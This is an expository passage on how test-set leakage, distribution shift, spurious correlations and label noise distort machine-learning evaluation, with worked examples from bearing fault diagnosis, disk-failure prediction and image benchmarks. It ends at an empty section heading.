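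A rolling bearing has two steel rings, called races, with balls or rollers between them. A defect on a race or a ball causes a small impact each time the rolling parts pass over it, and a vibration sensor on the housing picks them up. To collect labelled data, a laboratory mounts a bearing with a known defect on a test rig and records it many times. In several public datasets each physical bearing has only one label, so every recording of bearing 7, for example, has the label "inner-race fault".

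Bearing 7 also has quirks unrelated to its fault, such as how it sits in the housing. If its recordings are split between the training and test sets, a model can recognise the bearing and repeat the label it saw in training. It will then get the test recordings right without having learned what an inner-race fault looks like, and it will have no basis for diagnosing a new bearing when the plant fits one.

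The true risk from earlier can be rewritten to show this. Let $b$ be a bearing drawn from the population $Q$ of bearings that the model will meet. The risk is then

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid b}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

If the same $B$ bearings supply both the training and the test recordings, the test estimates something else:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid b_i}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

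The test recordings are new, but the engineer fitted $f$ to other recordings of the same bearings, so the measured error is a training error with respect to bearings. More recordings of these bearings would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to $R(f)$.

### Four ways to divide the recordings

Vieira and colleagues distinguish four kinds of split by what the training and test sets have in common.

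| Split | New in the test set | Shared with the training set |
|---|---|---|
| By segment | A different part of the recording | Recording, operating condition, bearing |
| By repetition | A different recording | Operating condition, bearing |
| By operating condition | A different load or speed | Bearing |
| By bearing | A different physical bearing | Test rig |

Segments of one continuous recording can leak even if they do not overlap, because they share the same background. A split by operating condition may also leak, because the same bearing appears in both the training and test sets, and vibration patterns specific to that bearing can persist when the load changes. This split is the most likely to convince a careful reader, since it tests the model at a load or speed it has not seen.

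Overlapping windows make the problem worse. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on NASA's IMS bearing data, which has four classes. The researchers cut the data into windows that each started one time step after the last, then assigned the windows to training and test at random. The network reached 99.90% accuracy. When they instead assigned individual rows at random before building the windows, each window combined unrelated moments, and accuracy dropped to 21.7%, slightly below chance. A bad split can therefore make a model look worse than it is, though researchers are unlikely to publish such a result.

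### Forty-eight simulated bearings

Vieira and colleagues simulated 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings, with 40 samples per bearing, to show the effect where the right answer is known. Each sample has 51 numbers. Three are evidence of a fault and average 1.5 on a faulty bearing and 0 on a healthy one. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing, and a bearing's own identity feature averages 8. All the numbers have random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

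The best possible rule for a new bearing can use only the three fault features. It averages them, which reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and predicts a fault if the average is above 0.75, halfway between the two groups. The rule is right whenever the noise does not carry the average across that line:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75}{1/\sqrt{3}}\right) = \Phi(1.30) \approx 90.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier can beat 90.30% on bearings it has not seen, except by luck in a small sample.

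Recognising a known bearing is much easier. A cutoff of 4 on its identity feature is four standard deviations below the bearing's average, so noise pushes a reading below the cutoff only about 3 times in 100,000.

The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier and a decision tree. Logistic regression gives every feature its own weight, so it can memorise many bearings at once. The decision tree classified each sample using at most three yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, so it had little room to memorise. On new samples from the training bearings, both classifiers scored above the 90.30% ceiling, and logistic regression looked like the better model. On unseen bearings, the tree was more accurate when the training set had four or more bearings.

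So the leaked test inflated the scores and also ranked the classifiers in the wrong order. An engineer who expected every score to be a little too high but still chose the highest would have deployed the worse model. Training on more bearings improved both classifiers' performance on unseen bearings and narrowed the gap between the leaked and valid scores.

A score above the ceiling proves that something is wrong, but nobody knows the ceiling for real bearings. The researchers also chose the simulation's values of 8 and 1.5, which make a bearing's identity much easier to detect than its fault. Real recordings are needed to tell how closely real bearings match this.

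### One model and several test sets

Earlier studies compared ways of splitting real data and found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when the test bearings were absent from the training set. Vieira and colleagues point out that holding out whole bearings also leaves fewer for training, which probably makes the model worse. The drop could therefore come from removing the leakage, from having fewer training bearings, or from both.

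They solve this by training a model once and changing only the test set, so any difference in score has to come from the test. They use the same convolutional network (a neural network that scans a signal for local patterns) throughout, without tuning its settings for each case. The network gives a separate score for each fault type, and the macro AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for those scores.

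They applied this design to three public datasets:

- **University of Ottawa.** Twenty bearings, five for each of four fault types. The laboratory recorded each one when healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong fault. The network trained on the first 80% of the healthy and weak-fault recordings from 12 bearings.
- **Paderborn University.** Six healthy bearings, six with inner-race damage and five with outer-race damage. The damage developed in tests that wore the bearings out at an accelerated rate. Each of the 17 bearings has 20 repeated recordings under each of four operating conditions. The network trained on 15 repetitions from three of the conditions, without the last quarter of each recording.
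- **Case Western Reserve University.** Bearings in which the laboratory had cut defects of known sizes, recorded at four motor loads. The network trained on just three recordings, one for each fault type, at one load and with one defect size.

The network received the vibration as either the raw signal over time, its strength at each frequency, or its envelope spectrum. The envelope spectrum shows how often bursts of vibration repeat, so it responds to the regular impacts of a defect.

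| Data and input | New bearings | Same bearings, new condition or severity | Same bearings and condition, new recording | Same recordings, later part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, frequency | 90.2% | 94.2% | – | 100% |
| Paderborn, time | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Paderborn, frequency | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn, envelope | 77.0% | 87.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Case Western, time | 63.2% | 100% | – | 100% |

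A network trained on the raw Paderborn signal scores nearly perfectly on new recordings of bearings it was trained on, but does little better than chance on new bearings. Testing it under a different operating condition removes only about a quarter of the inflation in its score, so splitting the data by condition gives little protection against leakage.

The leak adds only four points on the Ottawa data, and two details of the experiment probably help keep it small. The shared-bearing test replaced some strong-fault recordings with strong-fault recordings from the training bearings, so at most a third of the test set leaked. The training data also included each training bearing in both healthy and faulty states, so recognising a bearing could indicate which fault to expect but not whether it was present yet.

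The Case Western comparison is harder to interpret because each defect size in that dataset is on a different bearing, so testing on new bearings also changes the defect size. Some of the drop from 100% to 63.2% may come from that change. The drop also varied by fault type. On new bearings, a network trained on one of the sets of three recordings reached 94.8% for inner-race faults, 78.7% for ball faults and only 53.9% for outer-race faults. A single example of an inner-race fault was therefore enough for the network to learn something that also worked on other bearings.

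To see what the network relied on, the researchers looked at the internal features with the largest weights in its decisions. These features took similar values for all recordings of the same bearing, whatever the load, but inconsistent values on other bearings with the same fault, as one would expect if the network had learned to recognise individual bearings.

The reported p-values, as low as about $10^{-10}$, should not be taken literally because they treat 20 random splits as independent experiments, although every split reuses the same few bearings. The size of the gaps and their presence in three datasets from different laboratories are stronger evidence of leakage.

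The choice of split also affects which input an engineer would use. Under the leaky split by condition, the frequency input has the highest Paderborn score, at 92.3%. On new bearings it scores 61.3%, almost 16 points below the envelope spectrum's 77.0%.

In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned their models and tested them only on unseen bearings. The network's best averages were 93.1% on the Ottawa data and 79.6% on the Paderborn data. On the Case Western data, a random forest using measurements engineers designed for bearings beat the network, 85.1% to 74.5%. Despite its 79.6% average on the Paderborn data, the network would have to raise a false alarm on 60% of the recordings without an outer-race fault to catch 90% of those with one.

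Scores also rose when the training set included more bearings, even though the researchers kept the total amount of training the same. A plant will therefore likely gain more from recording ten new bearings than from recording those already in its training set ten more times.

### How many studies have this fault

Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review of bearing research from 2008 to 2020, which found that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data used designs open to this kind of leakage. Another review, of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, found a rigorous split in only six.

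Vieira and colleagues then examined 18 papers from 2025, none of which described a split by bearing. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. The researchers drew ten papers at random from one journal and gathered the other eight from elsewhere. The sample is too small and informal to give a rate for the whole field.

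The leakage is partly due to the structure of the Case Western data, because the laboratory used only one pair of healthy bearings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) kept each faulty bearing in either the training set or the test set, but concluded that any division of the healthy recordings must leak. Vieira and colleagues avoid this by using recordings in which only one of the motor's two bearings is faulty. They train on healthy signals from one end of the motor and test on healthy signals from the other, and discard the recordings in which both bearings are healthy. This leaves only one healthy bearing for training and one for testing, which is very little evidence about healthy bearings in general.

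The laboratory that published the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy, and two later papers also reported strong results, even though all three seem to have kept the training and test bearings apart. Vieira and colleagues say the instructions in these papers are clear, but they could not reproduce the results.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Across 100 random splits, the tuned network's Paderborn score had a standard deviation of 13 points, so a favourable choice of test bearings could give a score well above the average. Or the earlier methods may be better, in which case 79.6% understates what a model can learn from these data. Neither explanation would make the leaked scores reliable, because in the fixed-model experiment the same network scored 54.3% or 98.6% depending only on which recordings were in the test set.

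### When a test on the same bearings is fair

Vieira and colleagues recommend splitting by bearing because plants replace bearings during maintenance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the time of the prediction, the target population and the intended use, so a split that leaks for one use can be sound for another.

Suppose the plant wants a model only for the bearings now in its forty pumps, and each bearing has one label, as in the Paderborn data. The engineer must already know every bearing's diagnosis to train the model, so a high test score on those same bearings would show that the model can reproduce diagnoses the plant already has.

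Testing on a bearing that also appears in the training data becomes useful when the bearing's condition changes. An engineer could train on the months when pump 12 was healthy and test on the month when its bearing began to fail. Vieira and colleagues do not count this as leakage, because recognising the bearing would not give the model the right answer. A model that had memorised "pump 12 is healthy" would miss the fault. Testing on later recordings of the same bearing is also right when the crew has already found a weak fault and wants to track its growth, because the model will have that bearing's history when it is deployed.

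Even a random split of windows can be appropriate. If a logger drops a few minutes of data and the engineer wants to fill the gap, the model will have the readings on both sides. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict how a tiny drone moves, tests whether shared recordings change the scores when the goal is to predict new flights. It likewise does not claim that every random split of windows is invalid.

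Engineers also have to choose which unit to keep together when they split the data, and the obvious choice may be wrong. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict how soon programmers will remove a line of code. The models are scored by concordance, the share of pairs that they put in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, but about 0.75 when they split by commit, the batch of changes in which a programmer added the lines. Lines from one commit can be in several files and tend to be kept or removed together, so splitting by file left related lines in both the training and test sets. When the models predicted forward in time, concordance was 0.72.

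Splitting by repository, so that every test line came from an unfamiliar project, gave the lowest scores. The researchers consider this a test of a different question, how well a model transfers to new projects. A plant could make the same mistake by holding out whole machines when the model will only be used on the machines it trained on, and the score would be too low.

Many plants do not record which physical bearing is in which machine. For these plants, Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out all the data from some sensors. Neighbouring sensors can pick up the same bearing, so it is safer to hold out groups of nearby sensors, or entire machines if the plant has enough of them.

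### Disk failures and leakage through time

Leakage can also occur when a model trains on data from after the period it has to predict. Disk drives are useful for studying this because data centres run many of them and log them every day. *Improving Service Availability of Cloud Systems by Predicting Disk Error* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that Microsoft applied in its Azure cloud service. The model combines the drives' sensor readings with signals from the rest of the system and ranks disks by how likely they are to develop errors soon. Operators can then move customers' virtual machines to healthy disks before an error interrupts them.

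Such a model always predicts the future from the past. Ordinary cross-validation, however, splits the records into parts at random and tests on each part after training on the others, so some training records may be later than the test records.

Splitting daily drive records at random can inflate the score in two ways. A drive's readings barely change from one day to the next, so the split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, as it does with overlapping pump windows. Keeping each drive's records together prevents this, but the model can still learn from failures that happened after the test records were made. Suppose a faulty batch of drives begins to fail in July. If the engineer assigns whole drives at random, some of the July failures will be in the training set, and the model can learn that the batch is bad. It will then correctly flag other drives from that batch in their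 June records, using information that was not available in June.

Information about a drive's origin does matter to these models. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses records that the storage company Backblaze publishes about its drives. When the forecasting models predict failures within the next year, a third of the improvement in fit from their inputs comes from the drive's model, cohort, age and observation history. Using this information is legitimate if it was available on the day of the forecast.

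Researchers split the Backblaze records in different ways. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) randomly divides 2,444 failed drives into 1,956 for training and 488 for testing. This grouped split keeps any drive from appearing in both sets, but the model can still train on failures that happened after those in the test set. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) uses a time-ordered split. It trains on the first 18 months of a three-year record, then feeds in the later months in order, as they would arrive in practice.

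A time-ordered split also reveals changes that a random one hides. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) reports that the failure rate in three years of Backblaze data fell from 0.19% in the first month to 0.01% in the sixteenth, then rose to around 0.09% by the end. As with the pumps, alarms become less reliable when failures are rarer, even if the model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. This is distribution shift, not leakage, but a random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of months, so the test score is an average that may not describe any month well.

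Splitting the records by date does not always prevent leakage. If the label means "fails within 30 days", the label of a record from 20 June depends on what happens until 20 July. With a cutoff at 1 July, that training record contains information from the test period, so the engineer also has to leave out the last 30 days of training records.

Random and time-ordered tests can give very different results for the same model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models on measurements that the Canadian vessel *Sir Wilfrid Laurier* logged every second. With a random split, a random forest explained 99% of the variation in fuel consumption ($R^2$ = 0.99), and the four linear models explained between 71% and 80%. With a split by date, the random forest and the other tree-based model scored far lower on the test data than on the training data.

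Under the random split, every model had similar scores on the training and test data. Because both sets contained near-copies of the same data, memorising the training data would raise both scores. Similar scores therefore could not rule out memorisation, although engineers usually take them as a sign that it has not happened.

### Leakage across the sciences

Leakage extends well beyond bearings and disks. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers that report errors in 17 fields, from medicine to political science. Leakage appeared in every field and affected 294 papers in total. They divide leakage into eight types, which the table illustrates with the pump plant.

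| Type of leakage | What it could look like in the pump plant |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The engineer reports accuracy on the training windows |
| Preprocessing on all the data | The engineer scales vibration by an average that includes the test windows |
| Feature selection on all the data | The engineer picks the sensors that best predict failure in all the windows, including the test windows |
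| Duplicates | The logger stores an hour twice, and the copies land on opposite sides |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include notes that the crew writes after a repair |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on June and predicts May |
| Dependent samples | Recordings of one bearing are on both sides |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The test covers one plant, but the claim covers all plants |

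The bearing studies belong under dependent samples and the disk example under temporal leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for dependent samples when the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence, so a test on the same bearings is fair for some uses. They also cite a medical study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had tissue images from the same patients in both the training and test sets.

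The figure of 294 is a lower bound because most of the reviews behind it checked only the text of each paper and could not find errors in the code. But the figure doesn't measure what share of all studies is wrong, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a representative sample of research. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One entry is a review that found temporal leakage in three of nine studies of IT operations, the field that includes disk-failure prediction.

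Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading journals had claimed that complex machine learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. All of those papers had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantively better. The same thing happened in the bearing simulation, where the model with more room to memorise gained more from the leak. (There, logistic regression was the one with more room.)

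Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions about how a study handled its data, to help researchers find leakage before publication. Researchers are asked to justify their choices with precise arguments, which requires knowledge of the field as well as of statistics. For example, an engineer can't use a general procedure to determine whether a repair note existed at the time of the prediction, or whether two bearings came from the same faulty batch.

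Their last type, sampling bias, is broader than the usual meaning of leakage. If a test covers only one plant, everything it shares with the training set may also be present when the model is used there, so the score may predict performance in that plant quite well. The error is applying the score elsewhere. Vieira and colleagues give an example of a problem that splitting the data by bearing would not catch. If a laboratory recorded all its faulty bearings with some electrical interference and its healthy ones without it, a model could detect the interference instead of the faults. The score would then be close to perfect even though every test bearing was new.

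## Whether a higher test score predicts better results under changed conditions

An engineer choosing between two pump models only needs the one with the higher test score to be the better one in the next plant, even if the scores themselves don't hold up there. Leakage can put models in the wrong order, as it did with the 48 simulated bearings, and so can a shortcut, as in the two-cue example. But researchers built both examples to fail, and results from large collections of real models are more encouraging.

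### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests to large neural networks, and measured their accuracy on pairs of test sets. Each pair had an in-distribution set, held out from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution set, drawn from elsewhere. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. On many pairs, the points fell close to a rising straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains.

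| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A recreation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A recreation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

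Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The lines are also much straighter on this scale.

The correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and its sign tells the engineer whether models that do better on the ordinary test tend to do better or worse on the shifted one. The slope is the share of an improvement, in probit units, that carries over. Even a perfect correlation allows a large drop in accuracy. Take a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7:

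| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Error rate, ordinary → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 20% → 27.8% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 5% → 12.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 1% → 5.2% |

The ranking is unchanged, but the best model makes five times as many errors as its offline score predicted. A plant that used that score to decide the size of its repair crew would have far too few workers, even though it had picked the right model.

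Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating offline scores to scores under changed conditions, but rarely off it. If that held everywhere, engineers could maximise the offline score and ignore how the next plant differs.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple explanation of the line. Suppose half the pumps are faulty ($y = +1$) and half are healthy ($y = -1$), and each pump has $d$ readings with mean $y\mu$ and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\!\left(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\right)$. In the new plant, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

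$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{old}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second varies from model to model, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ because, with many readings, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights fixed in advance.

The argument depends on $\Delta$ being unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of $\Delta$. A broken spurious correlation can have a similar effect without an adversary. If the new plant assigns heavy loads at random, the change affects only the load cue, which some models weight heavily and others ignore.

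They also found exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs cut $R^2$ to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs.

A high $R^2$ is also less useful for choosing between two good models than it seems, because much of it can come from the difference between good and poor ones. Suppose the models' shifted scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and $R^2$ is 0.98. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.07$, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model near 88%. If two candidates are half a point apart on the ordinary test, the line gives only weak grounds for preferring one. The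 underspecified image classifiers described earlier had almost equal ordinary scores but differed by several points under pixelation.

### Shifts that leave the shortcut working

Researchers have often read the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted tests as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon. If they were common, models that relied on them would score higher on the ordinary test and lower on the shifted one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most of the benchmarks could not have detected the harm, because their shifted data do not differ from the training data in a way that makes relying on the spurious correlations fail.

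In the two-cue example, the load rule is more accurate than the vibration rule wherever the load cue agrees with the label more than 80% of the time. If the engineer tests both rules in a second plant where the load cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, the load rule wins again, by 90% to 80%. This is an out-of-distribution test, but it doesn't measure what happens when the load cue no longer predicts the label.

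An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states this condition more generally. A benchmark reliably tests whether a model relies on a spurious correlation if the correlation reverses in the shifted data, or if its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, but the 2025 paper found one in most of the leading benchmarks it examined. That would help explain why ordinary training so often does as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to avoid shortcuts.

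However, a benchmark without a line is not necessarily a good one. Random pixel noise weakened the line in Miller and colleagues' experiments without requiring any spurious correlation to change. An audit of benchmarks also cannot determine how often shortcuts fail in practice. If most real changes are as mild as the ones in the benchmarks, choosing the model with the highest ordinary score will usually work, even if it uses a shortcut.

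A later version of the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that alter the usual associations in medical or economic data. At the pump plant, a natural intervention would be management rebuilding the concrete base or changing the rule for which pumps run at heavy load. Records from just after such a change are more informative than a larger sample from another plant that follows the old rule.

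### Wrong labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which higher test accuracy can go with lower accuracy on shifted data: some training labels are wrong, the model has enough capacity to fit them, and the inputs include many features that are irrelevant to the task or only spuriously related to it.

The relevant features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits such a label has to put weight on other features. Suppose a typical faulty pump gets a score of 1 from its vibration, and the model has also given weights of size 0.05 to 100 irrelevant readings in order to memorise bad work orders. In the original plant, each of these readings varies around zero with a variance of 0.1. The variations mostly cancel, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only $0.05 \times \sqrt{100 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$, too small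 to change many predictions. Suppose every irrelevant reading in the new plant moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. These effects add up, so the score falls by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 = 1.25$ and the model classifies the faulty pump as healthy.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. If $k$ irrelevant features all have weights of size $\tau$, no case scores above $C$, and the shift moves the features against their weights by $\gamma$ on average, then the probability that a positive prediction flips is at least

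$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\left(\gamma - \frac{C}{k\tau}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that $k\tau\gamma$ is larger than $C$. Here $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies from case to case. More data can make matters worse. With a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and fitting them spreads weight over more irrelevant features. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of the labels flipped, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

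The simulation is harsh, though, because the researchers moved the irrelevant features against the signs of the model's weights after training it. Miller and colleagues' theorem excludes this kind of adversarial shift, so the simulation demonstrates a mechanism but not how often it operates.

Their satellite experiment is better evidence because an existing benchmark supplied the shifted test set, made up of images taken after a cutoff date. The task was to classify the facility in each image as one of five types. The researchers selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of facility types with regions of the world, which made region a spurious feature. They also added label noise with probability 0.5. They then trained about 400 networks of different designs and widths and compared four situations.

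| Training situation | Correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label noise and the regional pairing, every training label fitted | Negative |
| The regional pairing without label noise, every training label fitted | Positive |
| Label noise and the regional pairing, training labels not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Label noise without the regional pairing | Almost zero |

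Neither the spurious correlation nor the noise alone reversed the relationship between test scores and results under changed conditions. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, that relationship was positive with little label noise and became negative as the noise increased.

A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than most engineers would tolerate, and the researchers built the regional correlation themselves. Still, a pump plant has milder versions of all these conditions: wrong tags on work orders, many irrelevant sensor readings, and accidental correlations created by clerks and schedules. The third row of the table suggests that stopping training before the model has fitted every label is an easy precaution. An engineer who instead keeps adding noisy records and enlarging the network may see the offline score rise while performance in the next plant falls.

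### Averages over a shifted test set

Even where the line slopes upwards, it describes an average over many examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of standard shifted test sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, first trains hundreds or thousands of models and records which shifted examples each one classifies correctly. For a fixed subset size $S$, it then searches for the $S$ examples on which shifted accuracy has the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy.

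Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(acc_{ID},\, acc_{OOD}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Only the choice of shifted examples changes, not the models or their ordinary scores.

The table lists the largest subset for which the correlation is still negative, which the researchers define as −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

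| Shifted test data | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
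| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new location | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result is a correlation of −0.83 for models that decided whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, measured on a subset of 50,000 X-rays, or 70% of the test set. The results on sketches give almost no support for a hidden reversal. At hospital 5, the positive rank correlation suggests that a few extreme models account for the negative correlation at that subset size. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their findings, which seems right for the X-rays and the comments but too broad for the sketches and hospital 5.

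Subsets on which good models do badly might simply contain hard examples, such as blurred images. The researchers therefore compared each selected subset with an equally large set of the most misclassified examples. Weak models cannot do much better than strong ones on examples that nearly every model gets wrong, and the correlation on the hardest examples was usually near zero. But hard examples can also produce a negative correlation. On the 7,500 hardest X-rays it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 on a set of the same size found by OODSelect.

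### Whether selection can manufacture the effect

Choosing examples after seeing the results can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 shifted examples and model B on 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72, only A on 18, only B on 8, and neither on 2. If 11 of the examples that only A got right are removed, B beats A by 80 to 79 on the remaining 89. The worse model then scores higher on a subset containing 89% of the test set, although no spurious correlation was involved. The size of a subset is therefore weak evidence by itself.

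Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by holding out some models from the selection. They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose among selections, and the last 20% to compute the reported correlations. If the selection had only exploited accidental errors of particular models, as in the example with A and B, the reversal should have disappeared in the last 20%.

They also ran several other checks:

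- Random subsets of the same size nearly always kept the positive correlation.
- On the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and the models used for testing came from different families of network designs.
- Subsets that OODSelect chose separately at different sizes overlapped more than chance would produce.
- Choosing the examples least similar to the training images did not find the negative correlations, so unusual appearance alone does not explain them.

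These checks make it likely that the examples share something that affects many models in the same way, but it may be wrong labels rather than a spurious correlation. A model is marked correct on a mislabelled X-ray only if it misreads the image, so more accurate models score lower on mislabelled X-rays. Held-out models would show the same pattern. The comparison with the hardest examples does not fully rule out mislabelling either, because weak models would be marked correct on many mislabelled X-rays. Asking radiologists to reread a sample from the subset would help separate the two explanations.

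The subset's contents offer some clues. Of the selected X-rays, 68% had the label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in patients' sex and race. At the wildlife location, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest looked more like the training data. Most datasets have no such patient records, so Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished each subset. For the sketches, the suggestions included "extreme weather conditions", but the researchers say that this procedure did not give reliable results.

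One objection to the whole approach is that a correlation which helps across the full test set should not count as spurious. If a hospital's patients resemble the full set, the model with the higher ordinary score will probably make fewer errors there. Suppose that model scores 4 points higher than another on 70% of the patients and 3 points lower on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is 1.9 points higher, but it does worse on the smaller group, so a clinic that mostly treats those patients should choose the other model. Neither the hospital nor the clinic can tell from the average which situation it is in. The conference version of the paper makes the weaker claim that the line "can be" an artifact of averaging, where an earlier version had "is often".

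### Estimating accuracy without labels

A new plant can supply thousands of unlabelled readings long before it has recorded enough failures to test a model. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from these readings alone. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its own predictions. Others measure how often separately trained models agree. They rely on an earlier finding, noted by Sanyal and colleagues, that agreement between neural networks on ordinary data also tends to predict their agreement on shifted data.

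In the two-cue model, average confidence and agreement between copies of the model can both fail to reveal a drop in accuracy. The model's confidence is 98.7% when the cues agree and 82.6% when they don't. In the original plant the cues agree 77% of the time, so average confidence is 95.0%, which matches accuracy. In the plant that assigns loads at random, the cues agree half the time, and average confidence falls only to 90.7% while accuracy falls to 50%. Agreement between copies gives no sign of this drop, because every copy follows the load cue and makes the same mistakes.

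*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy without labels and finds that they fail under strong spurious correlations. This is probably because, as in this example, unlabelled inputs can show that the cues have changed but not which cue is still right. Inspecting a few dozen pumps would settle that. If the true accuracy is 50%, an engineer who inspects 40 pumps will find about 20 wrong predictions, where the model's confidence implied about 4.

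### From one shifted test to another

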